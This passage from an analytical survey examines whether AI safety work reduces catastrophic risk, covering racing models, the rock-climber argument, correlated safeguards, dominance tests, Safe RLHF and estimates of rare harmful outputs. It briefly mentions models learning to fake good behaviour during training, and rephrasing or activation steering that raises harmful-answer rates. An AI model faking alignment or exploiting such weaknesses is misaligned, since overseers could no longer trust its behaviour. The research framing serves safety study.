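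The cancellation depends on what happens if a developer waits. Tan assumes that the developer's rival then deploys at once, with the same chance of ruin. If waiting might lead both to deploy later and more safely, the size of the disaster matters again. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can observe each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster can occur whenever the more advanced firm's capabilities are ahead of that knowledge. When the hazard is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, they may either race or keep pace with safety knowledge, and when the hazard is high enough, racing forever is no longer an equilibrium.

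Two kinds of safety progress therefore have opposite effects on the firms' behaviour. Faster growth in safety knowledge makes restraint easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps pace with safety can still advance quickly. But making it less dangerous to get ahead of safety encourages racing. In an invented example, the hazard is constant, joint racing would raise profits by 10 percent a year, and safety knowledge advances at half of the firms' maximum speed. Keeping pace is then more profitable for both firms than racing only if the hazard of racing is above 5 percent a year. If safety work cuts that hazard from 6 to 4 percent, firms that had been keeping pace at no risk would both prefer to race and accept a risk of 4 percent a year.

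Even at 6 percent, each firm might be tempted to cheat, especially if it could hide its progress. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer a firm can keep new capabilities secret, the harder restraint is to sustain. They also find that faster safety progress never entirely rules out racing, even when safety knowledge grows almost as fast as the firms can advance.

### How much of the gain racing gives back

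*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* quantifies the difference between direct and total effects, using the model of safety knowledge and hazard over time described earlier. Three labs choose how much computing power to use for capability research. Each bears a third of the hazard that its own speed adds but gets the full benefit of arriving sooner, including a better chance of winning a commercial prize. In the main case, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Under a common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough.

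The table shows what happens when safety research becomes more productive. Before the labs respond, half of their computing power goes to capability research.

| Productivity of safety research | Probability of catastrophe at the old speed | After labs adjust their speed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 59% |
| 2 times | 32% | 44% |

Faster racing offsets between 26 and 34 percent of the gain. The labs speed up because an extra month of safety research would remove less future hazard, which makes delay less valuable to them. Dominance still holds in every row. Since the figures come from an invented scenario, they are better evidence that a partial offset is possible than that it would be about 30 percent.

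Devoting more computing power to safety has a similar effect. If every lab had to raise the share it uses for safety from 5 to 25 percent, the labs would also raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 percent, taking computing power away from serving customers. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be 4 percent. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop AI.

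One lab slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule that applies to all labs. If one lab almost stopped capability research, the other two would cut the share of their computing power they spend on it only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe would be 57 percent, compared with 6 percent if all three slowed to the same level. Adding labs raises the probability, from 53 percent with two labs to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for firms that share a fixed pool of resources, whereas here each new lab brings its own computing power.

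### Safety rules for suppliers and their customers

Developers also respond to the companies that build on their models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general-purpose developer that first invests in safety and performance, and a specialist that then adapts the system for a particular use, such as healthcare. The two companies share the revenue, and a regulator can set a minimum level of safety for either or both.

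An invented example shows how a minimum can lower safety. Suppose that each unit of safety in the final product earns $1 billion, which the two companies split equally. Adding an amount *y* of safety costs a company $y² billion. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, for a total of 0.5, and makes $187.5 million from safety after costs. Now a regulator requires the specialist's final product to have safety of at least 0.4. The developer can add nothing, knowing that the specialist will have to reach 0.4 alone. The developer then makes more, $200 million, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

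The rule backfires because it is weak enough that the market would have met it anyway, but strong enough that the developer can rely on it. A minimum of 0.3 would change nothing in the example, since the developer would earn only $150 million by leaving the work to the specialist. A minimum of 0.6 would raise safety to 0.6 if the specialist stayed in the market. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule on specialists backfires whenever costs are quadratic and the market would otherwise produce some safety and some performance. The result also holds if safety makes performance cheaper or somewhat more expensive.

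In this model, rules that apply only to the general-purpose developer do not backfire, and rules for both companies can benefit everyone. In the example, a regulator could require the developer to add 0.5 and the final product to reach 1. Each company would then make $250 million, and safety would double. Neither would do this voluntarily, because each pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue.

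In Tsoy's model of safety-training data, extra work by the supplier does not make the system less safe. The firm that uses the system bears the losses from accidents, so it reduces its own data only as much as the supplier's contribution makes up for. In the model of Laufer and colleagues, by contrast, a rule that applies to the specialist guarantees that someone else will do the safety work the supplier leaves out.

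The two results are compatible because one concerns extra effort by the supplier and the other a legal minimum for its customers. Laufer and colleagues also find that a rule does not backfire when it applies only to the supplier. A regulator choosing between the models should ask which company the rule would apply to, whether the rule requires more safety effort than the market already provides, and whether the supplier can respond by reducing its own effort.

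### Where dominance survives

All of these models assume that more safety work reduces harm if nothing else changes. They differ in whether the improvement survives everyone's responses.

| Model | Does the improvement survive? |
|---|---|
| One developer | Not if it values life without AI and can keep adding capability; yes once capability reaches its limit |
| Safety-performance tradeoff (Modeling Cooperation) | Yes at the performance boundary; away from it, rivals may cancel the whole gain |
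| Race between two states (Stafford and colleagues) | Not if the improvement persuades a cautious state to take larger risks |
| Price of computing power (Jensen and colleagues) | For identical developers, cheaper computing power raises safety only if θ is below α/β |
| Race to AGI (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues) | Extra resources lower conditional doom risk only with few enough firms |
| Shared ruin (Tan) | Partly, if the prize grows over time and safety research speeds up |
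| Racing or keeping pace (Fudenberg and Koh) | Not if a lower hazard makes firms stop keeping pace with safety |
| Prizes and shared hazard (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*) | Yes in the cases above, but about 30 percent smaller |
| Minimum safety rules (Laufer and colleagues) | Not if a weak rule binds only the specialist |
| Safety data from a supplier (Tsoy) | Yes, though firms collect less data themselves |

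The models of catastrophe in the table have only one size of disaster, so an adjustment can change the probability of that disaster but cannot make the loss distributions cross. These models therefore cannot represent a change like the one from A to D.

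## When safety work makes failures rarer but larger

Distribution D has fewer accidents than A but more catastrophes. A developer could cause this change by taking greater risks in response to extra safety, but safety work can also cause it when nobody's plans change. If small failures would have halted development, preventing them lets development continue until the systems can do more damage. Safety work may also lead many systems to rely on the same safeguard, so that they fail rarely but all at once. The public cannot count on developers to avoid such changes, because a developer with limited assets can gain from moving to D.

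### The doomed rock climber

The philosophy paper *AI safety: a climb to Armageddon?* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2025) compares AI development to a rock climb. A climber four feet above the ground asks an onlooker for chalk to improve her grip. The onlooker is certain that she will eventually fall, with or without chalk, and that chalk will only let her get higher first. A fall from four feet may break a few bones, but a fall from much higher could kill her, so the onlooker should refuse to give her the chalk.

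For AI, the argument has four premises:

- **Certain failure.** A safety failure will occur. One definition that Cappelen and colleagues offer is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- **Getting worse.** The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
- **Comparison.** Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
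- **Common decency.** Nobody should do something that they expect to make things worse.

Together, these premises imply that nobody should make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, and invite anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant to decide which premise to give up. They do not extend the argument to all safety measures, since sterilising surgical instruments, for example, does not lead to more dangerous instruments.

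People who worry about AI sometimes assert the "getting worse" premise themselves. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of argument, attributes a version of it to three pessimistic speakers. Ten speakers made the broader argument that technology is outrunning human control.

If failure is inevitable, damage grows with power, and safety work always postpones the first failure to a higher level of power, then the loss in every possible course of events is at least as large with safety work as without it. By the coupling argument, low effort therefore dominates high effort. The same is true if safety work only shifts the distribution of power at first failure upwards in the first-order sense.

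The "comparison" premise requires only that safety effort raise the average level of power at failure, which does not by itself make the expected loss larger. Suppose, as an invented example, that a failure at power level 1, 2 or 3 costs $1 billion, $10 billion or $1,000 billion. Low effort leads to failure at level 1 or level 3 with equal probability, while high effort leads to failure at level 2 with probability 0.9 and at level 3 with probability 0.1. High effort raises the average level at failure from 2 to 2.1 but lowers the expected loss from $500.5 billion to $109 billion. Cappelen and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that any action that raises the expected level of power at failure also makes the expected outcome worse. This assumption is partly about how safety measures work, not only about how dangerous powerful systems are.

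Failure is also certain only over a long enough period. If a safety measure delays the first failure from this decade to the next, the loss distribution for this decade improves.

### Three generations of models

The argument does not need certainty to cause trouble. Suppose that a developer plans three generations of models, and each fails with probability *h* if development gets that far. The first failure ends development. It costs $1 billion if it happens in the first generation, $10 billion in the second and $1,000 billion in the third. The worst outcome requires two successes and then a failure, so its probability is

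h × (1 − h)².

Lowering *h* makes the third model less likely to fail but more likely to exist. The table shows the result for several values of *h*.

| Chance that each generation fails | Any loss | Loss above $1 billion | Loss above $10 billion | Expected loss ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 |
| 50% | 87.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 128 |
| 33.3% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 14.8% | 150.7 |
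| 20% | 48.8% | 28.8% | 12.8% | 129.8 |
| 5% | 14.3% | 9.3% | 4.5% | 45.7 |

The chance of the worst outcome peaks when *h* is one third. Cutting *h* from 50 to 20 percent prevents almost half of all failures but raises the expected loss from $128 billion to $129.8 billion. The loss distributions for these two values of *h* cross in the same way as A and D. Cutting *h* to 5 percent instead improves the distribution at every level of loss and lowers the expected loss by almost two thirds.

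How much safety work is enough depends on the starting value of *h*. A developer that starts at 50 percent must reduce it below about 19 percent before the new distribution dominates the old one. One that starts at 90 percent must reduce it below 1 percent, because its models fail so early that they almost never reach the dangerous stage. If *h* starts at one third or less, any reduction produces dominance. With ten generations, of which only the last could cause a catastrophe, the threshold would be 10 percent instead of one third.

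The example assumes that safety work helps every generation equally. If it lowered *h* from 50 to 20 percent for the first two generations but left it at 50 percent for the third, the chance of the worst outcome would rise from 12.5 to 32 percent. If it helped only the third generation, that chance would fall to 5 percent, and the new distribution would dominate. Safety methods that work on today's models but fail on stronger ones are therefore the most likely to backfire.

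#### Whether small failures stop development

A more important assumption is that the first failure ends development. Suppose instead that each failure ends it with probability *s*, and that otherwise the developer carries on as planned. The chance that the third generation causes the $1,000 billion loss is then

h × (1 − sh)².

If *s* is one third or less, reducing *h* always makes this loss less likely. Even if half of all failures ended development, cutting *h* from 50 to 20 percent would lower the chance of this loss from 28 to 16 percent. So reducing *h* can make the loss more likely only if small failures are quite likely to prevent large ones.

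A small failure might prevent a larger one by persuading people to ban further development. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne's *AI Survival Stories* describes four layers of protection for humanity. Science may hit a barrier, governments may ban dangerous research, powerful systems may have goals that do not lead them to destroy humanity, or people may be able to detect and disable systems whose goals would. Survival depends partly on whether the layers fail independently. They do not if accidents build support for a ban, because better detection then prevents some of the accidents that would have led to one.

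Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, accept that accidents could have this effect but doubt that anyone should rely on it. Companies can describe a small accident as a glitch they will fix, while a very large one may come too late. There may also be no warning if a dangerous system behaves well until it is powerful enough to do otherwise. Preventing minor accidents also teaches engineers how to prevent catastrophic ones, the opposite of the case where safety work helps only the early generations.

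Sterri and Skjelbred also question whether it is permissible to let people be seriously harmed for the sake of a ban that may never happen or may prove unnecessary. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne respond that they want people to use accidents to win support for a ban, not to cause or permit them. This answers the ethical objection but weakens the case against safety work, because someone can try to prevent every accident and still campaign for a ban after the ones that happen anyway.

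### Replies to the climbing argument

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne consider three kinds of reply, which they call optimism, holism and mitigation.

Optimists deny that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues argue that expecting fewer disasters is not enough, because a longer wait makes the next disaster worse. Safety has to improve faster than danger grows, and they see three obstacles to this. First, safety measures depend on programmers, regulators and physical switches, none of which can be perfectly reliable. Second, safety requires increasing precision, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage. Third, although AI could help with safety, chance would sometimes put its power to harm ahead of its power to protect, even if both grew at the same rate. The later this happened, the worse the result would be.

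Whether these obstacles make failure certain depends on how the risk changes from one generation to the next. If the risk can never fall below 1 percent, the chance of avoiding failure is at most 37 percent over 100 generations and less than 1 percent over 500. But if it starts at 5 percent and halves with every generation, the chance of never failing is about 90 percent. Cappelen and colleagues give good reasons to doubt that the risk could keep halving forever, but less reason to expect hundreds of dangerous generations. If there are only a few, a modest risk in each leaves failure far from certain.

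The argument also weakens if damage has a maximum. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that once a climber is high enough for a fall to be fatal, climbing higher doesn't make the fall any worse. Similarly, once any failure would cause the worst possible loss, postponing it no longer makes it worse. They doubt that AI has such a limit, because some outcomes could be worse than extinction.

A holist accepts that safety measures make the first failure worse, but objects to judging them by the first failure alone. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it raises the death toll of the first attack from 2,000 to 30,000 but lowers the total from 432,000 to 430,000, and nobody would let the village be destroyed just to make the first attack smaller.

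Cappelen and colleagues reply that the later disasters are not certain in the case of AI. An attack on the village might alert the town, and AI that seems safe might attract more funding and so bring the final disaster forward. Both effects are possible, but the four premises do not establish either one. The holist is right about what to measure, since *L* is a total, and an argument that safety work is harmful has to show that it raises that total.

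Other holists hope that people will learn from a serious first failure, or think that the benefits of AI outweigh even a catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues reply to the first group that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse too. This assumes that the climbs are alike, which anyone who expects people to learn would deny. Cappelen and colleagues have no firm view about the second group, but point out that powerful AI could also produce long-lasting harms that offset its benefits.

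Mitigation means reducing the harm from a failure instead of preventing the failure, for instance by putting a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues answer that mitigation faces the same obstacles as prevention, and that some harm, such as death, is irreversible. They add that mitigation may change when failures happen. If damage grows steeply with power, a wider spread of power levels at failure raises the expected loss even when the average level stays the same. In the earlier example, certain failure at level 2 costs $10 billion, whereas an even chance of failure at level 1 or level 3 costs $500.5 billion on average. This is correct, and is the effect of a mean-preserving spread under convex disutility, but Cappelen and colleagues give no particular reason to expect mitigation to spread failures out.

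Imperfect mitigation can also greatly reduce the expected loss. Suppose that limiting what the third generation can do cuts the damage from its failure from $1,000 billion to $100 billion. With *h* at 50 percent, the expected loss falls from $128 billion to $15.5 billion, and the new distribution dominates the old one. Cutting *h* to 20 percent as well lowers the expected loss only slightly further, to $14.6 billion. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that some measures make failure both less likely and less damaging. Handles fixed to the rock make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab on the way down, so they may be a good idea even if she climbs higher.

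A simpler objection is that stopping is also a safety measure, just as the onlooker could tell the climber to come down. Many people who fear a catastrophe want developers to pause or halt. A halt does not raise the level of power at which AI first fails, so the "comparison" premise is false for it. In the example, safety work backfires only because development continues. If the developer stopped after two generations, the worst outcome would be impossible. The expected loss would be $3 billion with *h* at 50 percent and $1.8 billion with *h* at 20 percent, and the distribution at 20 percent would dominate the one at 50 percent.

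Cappelen and colleagues do not treat stopping as a separate reply, but they list a ban on some AI research among the policies their argument might support. The argument is therefore best understood as a warning about safety measures that let developers continue. It gives no reason to oppose measures that make them stop.

### Many systems with one safeguard

Safety work can also produce crossing distributions without changing how far development goes. Suppose that 100 organisations each run an AI system with a 1 percent chance of failing during the year. The failures are independent and cost $10 billion each. All 100 organisations then replace their own safeguards with the same, better one. Each system's chance of failing falls to 0.5 percent, but now they all fail together or not at all.

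| Systems that fail | Chance with separate safeguards | Chance with one shared safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 63.4% | 0.5% |
| At least 2 | 26.4% | 0.5% |
| At least 5 | 0.34% | 0.5% |
| At least 10 | About 1 in 13 million | 0.5% |
| All 100 | Practically zero | 0.5% |
| Expected total loss | $10 billion | $5 billion |

The shared safeguard halves the expected loss and makes it very unlikely, rather than likely, that any system will fail in a given year. But it also creates a 1 in 200 chance of losing $1,000 billion, which was almost impossible with separate safeguards. Even the increasing convex order does not rank the two distributions, because the shared safeguard lowers the overall expected loss but raises the expected loss above $10 billion from $3.66 billion to $4.95 billion. Some risk-averse people will therefore prefer the separate safeguards, despite their higher average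 loss.

None of the 100 organisations would notice the problem in its own figures. Each one's chance of losing $10 billion has halved, so its new loss distribution dominates its old one. The old and new distributions cross only for the total loss across all 100, because the organisations' losses are no longer independent.

#### Layers that fail together

Developers often stack several safeguards on one system, hoping that one will work when another fails. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show that the protection this gives depends heavily on whether the safeguards fail independently. If ten safeguards each fail 10 percent of the time and a disaster requires all ten to fail, the chance of disaster is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent and 1 in 10 if the safeguards always fail together.

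A small overlap can remove most of the benefit. Suppose each safeguard still fails 10 percent of the time, but a condition with a 1 percent probability defeats all ten at once. The chance of disaster is then about 1 percent, 100 million times higher than if the failures were independent. Adding safeguards vulnerable to the same condition would hardly lower it.

Dung and Mai compared seven methods of alignment, which means training or designing AI to behave as people intend, against seven conditions that might make them fail. They found that the three cheapest methods, which train a model on ratings from people, ratings from another AI, or answers from a weaker supervisor, share most of their weaknesses. All three could fail if a model learned early in training to fake good behaviour, or if judging an answer were not much easier than producing it.

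Two other methods overlap less in how they fail. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, while representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai think debate could expose the early deception that might defeat representation engineering, and that representation engineering avoids most of debate's weaknesses. But both could fail if a model generalised from its training in a dangerous way. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on theoretical argument instead of measured failure rates, so it is better evidence that overlaps exist than of how large they are.

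Adding an overlapping safeguard is not harmful in itself. If it stops everyday failures but seldom stops catastrophes, the result resembles C, which still dominates A. A shift like the one from A to D requires a further change, such as developers replacing varied safeguards with a single one, or removing other precautions because they trust the stack. Training against visible misbehaviour may also hide it more than prevent it.

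### When developers' systems are alike

Similar systems may also reach the public sooner. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms whose AI systems are each unsafe with probability λ. Similarity between the systems is a number ρ, which runs from 0 for independent risks to 1 for identical ones. The chance that both systems are unsafe is

λ² + ρλ(1 − λ).

When each system's chance of being unsafe, λ, is 10 percent, the chance that both are unsafe is 1 percent if the risks are independent and 10 percent if they are identical. The chance that at least one is unsafe falls from 19 to 10 percent between the same two cases. Suppose both firms adopt a common safety method that lowers λ to 8 percent but raises the correlation between the risks, ρ, from 0 to 0.5. The chance that at least one system is unsafe falls from 19 to 11.7 percent, but the chance that both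 are unsafe rises from 1 to 4.3 percent. If harm depends on the number of unsafe systems, the loss distributions cross.

Choi and colleagues mainly study when the firms deploy. Each can deploy immediately, which reveals whether its system is safe, or test privately and deploy later. A firm that deploys first keeps more than half of the market if its rival joins later. If the private tests are perfect, this advantage matters only when both systems are safe, because any unsafe system is off the market by the second period. Similar systems are more likely to both be safe, so similarity makes deploying first more valuable.

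An invented example, again with perfect tests, shows the effect. A safe system earns $10 billion in each period, an unsafe one costs its owner $8 billion, and each system is unsafe with probability 0.6. Deploying at once therefore loses $0.8 billion on average in the first period, or $0.4 billion for each firm if both do it. If only one firm deploys at once, it later keeps 72 percent of the market instead of 50 percent, but this advantage matters only when both systems are safe. With independent risks, that happens with probability 0.16, so the advantage is worth $0.35 billion on average and each firm waits, whatever its rival does. With identical risks, it happens with probability 0.4 and the advantage is worth $0.88 billion, so both firms deploy at once, although they would earn more together if both waited.

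Choi and colleagues call this a race to the bottom. They also find the opposite effect when tests are imperfect. If the firms' systems are alike, each firm can learn about its own system by watching what happens to its rival's, so each may wait for the other to deploy first. Waiting can reduce the firms' joint profit. But it may be welcome when a failure would do enormous damage and both periods matter equally, because the public is then better off if neither firm deploys in the first period.

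They suggest public support for open AI models, to weaken the advantage of going first, and wider access to computing power and data for academic researchers, to encourage different approaches. Supporting open models could backfire if everyone built on the same one. Their model leaves out spending on safety, so it does not show that safety work makes systems more alike. Safety work is more likely to have that effect if developers copy one another's safeguards or a regulator requires them all to use the same method.

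### Safety work that is less likely to backfire

Limits on the damage that the most capable systems can do are among the safer choices. They do not rely on small failures to stop development, and in the three-generation example they produced dominance at once. One example is a limit on how much money an AI agent can move without approval, provided that developers do not treat it as permission to build something more dangerous. Rules set in advance for when development must stop have a similar advantage, because they replace the small failures that might otherwise have stopped it.

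Among methods for preventing failures, those that work at least as well on stronger models as on weaker ones are less likely to backfire than those that mostly remove everyday faults. Safeguards with different weaknesses also deserve more support than their individual failure rates alone would justify. Dung and Mai recommend prioritising research on such safeguards, often even over methods that fail less but share more weaknesses with those already in use. In the example of the 100 organisations, keeping the old safeguards alongside the new one would have avoided most of the danger, as long as the old ones still worked when the new one failed.

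Reporting and recovery can replace some of the warnings lost by preventing accidents. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) attributes the record of safety-critical fields to their ability to report, contest and recover from mistakes, rather than to an absence of mistakes. It recommends that safety reviews assess whether an AI system improves or weakens an institution's ability to correct errors. If developers had to report near misses, the public could still learn from failures that safeguards had stopped.

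## Testing whether safety work shifts the distribution

Data could in principle show whether a given safety measure makes failures rarer, smaller, or rarer but larger. An analyst can refute dominance with good evidence that high effort makes losses above even one level more likely. Confirming dominance requires evidence at every level, including levels that no loss has reached so far.

### Comparing two samples

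Suppose an analyst has a sample of losses from periods of low effort and another from periods of high effort. The simplest test computes the share of each sample above every loss level, and finds the level where the high-effort share exceeds the low-effort share by the most. If there is no such level, the samples are consistent with dominance. If there is one, the analyst has to ask whether chance could have produced the gap. In the one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way of comparing samples, the probability of a gap of *g* or more between two samples of size *n* from the same distribution is at most about

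e^(−n × g²).

If samples of 1,000 periods each from the invented distributions A and D matched the true probabilities exactly, there would be 100 accidents under A and 40 under D, but five catastrophes under A and seven under D. The largest gap against dominance would be 0.002, which gives a p-value of 0.996, so the test would not reject dominance even though it is false. For a gap of this size to be significant at the usual 5 percent level, each sample would need about 750,000 periods.

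Testing a single loss level chosen in advance is much more efficient. The table shows roughly how many periods an analyst would need at each level of effort for an 80 percent chance of detecting each difference between A and D.

| Difference between invented A and D | Probability under A | Under D | Periods needed at each level of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer accidents | 0.10 | 0.04 | 220 |
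| Fewer losses above $1 billion | 0.03 | 0.015 | 1,200 |
| More losses above $10 billion | 0.005 | 0.007 | 18,000 |

With 1,200 periods of each kind, an analyst would probably have good evidence that D improves on A at the two lower thresholds, but almost none about the threshold that accounts for most of the expected loss. With 1,000 periods of each, the sample from D would contain fewer catastrophes than the sample from A about a quarter of the time.

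The result also depends on which hypothesis the analyst starts with. If the analyst assumes dominance until the data contradict it, a small sample will rarely reject it. The analyst can instead assume that dominance fails until there is evidence for it. But if losses have no upper limit, no sample can establish strict dominance, because there is always a level above which neither sample contains any observations. The analyst then has to restrict the range of losses or tolerate small violations.

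### When nothing has gone wrong

The high-effort sample often contains no catastrophes. If each of *n* independent trials fails with probability *p*, the chance of no failures is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent gives about 3/n as the largest *p* still reasonably compatible with seeing no failures.

After 600 periods without a catastrophe, the upper bound is 0.005, which equals the probability of a catastrophe under A. Even 600 clean periods are therefore barely enough to suggest that a developer has done better than A. A record of 100 clean periods is almost no evidence, since A would produce one 61 percent of the time and D 50 percent. Showing that a failure has a probability below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

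The trials also have to be independent. If 100 organisations rely on one shared safeguard, a year without failures is closer to one failure-free trial than to 100. Similarly, a million test runs provide little evidence about a flaw that appears only in circumstances the tests never create.

### Tolerating small violations

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*, made early use of dominance tests to compare language models. They relied on almost stochastic dominance, a relaxation that Leshno and Levy introduced in 2002. For losses, it works by pairing the two distributions quantile by quantile, as in the coupling described earlier, and squaring the difference between each pair of losses. Then

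violation ratio = squared differences where high effort has the larger loss / all squared differences,

with both totals weighted by probability. The ratio is 0 if high effort dominates and 1 if low effort does. High effort "almost" dominates if the ratio is no higher than a chosen threshold, which must be less than one half.

The drawback of this relaxation is that the violation ratio depends on how much worse one loss is than another, whereas dominance depends only on which is worse. The table compares D and E with A, first with losses in billions of dollars and then with the four outcomes graded 0, 1, 2 and 3.

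| Invented distribution compared with A | Violation ratio in dollars | Violation ratio in grades |
|---|---|---|
| D | 99.9% | 2.6% |
| E | 0.0007% | 61% |

When losses are measured in dollars, E almost dominates A and D does not come close. When they are measured in severity grades, D almost dominates A at a threshold of 5 percent, because moving up from grade 2 to grade 3 counts no more than moving up from grade 0 to grade 1. An analyst who scores harm on a short severity scale, as many safety tests do, could therefore approve D, the one distribution that makes catastrophes more likely. B and C have a ratio of 0 on either scale because they fully dominate A.

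Choosing a threshold is awkward when ranking many models, so Nitsure and colleagues propose relative dominance. This method averages each model's violation ratio against all the others and ranks the models from the lowest average to the highest. It always gives a complete ranking, even if the distributions cross. For the invented distributions, the ranking is E, B, C, A, D in dollars and D, B, C, A, E in grades, so the best and worst models swap places.

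In one comparison, they combined eight automatic measures of answer quality into one score for each of 5,000 samples. First-order dominance did not clearly order the models, so they preferred second-order dominance, which compares the averages of the worst scores. Flan-T5 was close to last in the dominance rankings but sixth by mean win rate, a common method that ignores how badly a model fails when it loses.

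Their test starts from the hypothesis that almost dominance does not hold, meaning that the violation ratio is above the threshold. It rejects this only if the ratio in the sample is far enough below the threshold. The theory behind the test assumes that scores lie within a fixed range, which is reasonable for marks given to answers but not for catastrophic losses. If losses follow a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2 or less, the squared differences can add up to infinity, which makes the violation ratio useless.

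### Training a model towards dominance

A developer can also try to produce dominance directly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict their preferences, then trains the first to score well on those predictions. A variant called Safe RLHF uses two learned scores, one for helpfulness and one for harmfulness, and maximises the average helpfulness score while keeping the average harmfulness score below a limit. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces that limit with a constraint based on first-order dominance over the starting model.

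The experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with seven variants of Safe RLHF that weighted parts of the cost distribution differently. Each was run with three random seeds. The learned cost model classified 55 percent of the starting model's answers as safe, compared with 93 percent after ordinary Safe RLHF and between 88 and 97 percent after the new variants. Five of the seven variants beat ordinary Safe RLHF.

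The best variant put all its weight on the worst 10 percent of answers. Compared with ordinary Safe RLHF, it improved this tail by 56.6 points on the study's scale, but its average cost was 12.5 points higher on a differently weighted scale, so neither model dominates the other. This variant also won fewer helpfulness comparisons. Another variant weighted every part of the distribution equally, which made it the closest to plain dominance. It produced safe answers 92 percent of the time, slightly less often than ordinary Safe RLHF.

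Another AI model judged which of two answers was less harmful on HarmBench, a set of adversarial requests not used in training. Five variants beat ordinary Safe RLHF more often than they lost to it. One of these, with weights that increase exponentially towards the tail, won 28 percent of comparisons, lost 20 percent and tied the rest. The equally weighted variant won 38 percent and lost 40 percent. The gains therefore seem to come more from giving the tail extra weight than from dominance itself.

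The constraint does not enforce dominance either. It requires a minimum total improvement, summed over the quantiles where the new model is better, and leaves out the quantiles where the new model is worse. For a move from A to D, the total would include the $0.195 billion improvement from rarer small accidents but not the $1.98 billion by which the largest losses got worse. Chittepu and colleagues state that their guarantee holds only if such reversals disappear, and report that they typically shrink towards zero during training. A constraint that penalised reversals would be closer to the assumption economists make.

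### Finding rare outputs

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a safe answer many times and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models whose developers had trained them to be safe. They first took one answer to each request, with the model always choosing the most probable next word, and then sampled 10,000 answers to each.

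| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples per request can change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request it had given them to more.

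Drawing 10,000 answers to every request is expensive, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They made an unsafe version of each model by altering its internal activations, and sampled answers from that version. Each harmful answer then counts with the weight

probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version.

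Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 10 under the unsafe version. In 500 samples, the unsafe version produces about 50 harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, which is the correct 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would produce no harmful answers 95 percent of the time, and the analyst could then conclude only that the probability was below about 0.6 percent.

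On their benchmarks, this method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, and a finite sample can miss kinds of harm that the unsafe version rarely produces. The results also depend on which answers another AI model classifies as harmful.

Small changes in wording could greatly change the estimated probability of a harmful answer. The researchers had another model rephrase the requests without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 percent with the worst of 25 rephrasings. A low probability for one wording is therefore poor evidence about how often the model will do harm in use. Predictions based on many wordings were more successful, and estimates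 from 30 percent of the rephrased requests gave a good forecast of how bad the worst of the rest would be.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula to show why testing a single answer can mislead. If each sampled answer is harmful with probability *q*, the chance of at least one harmful answer in *k* samples is 1 − (1 − q)^k. When *q* is 1 percent, the chance over 16 samples is about 15 percent. But a test that checks only the most probable answer will find no risk if that answer is safe.

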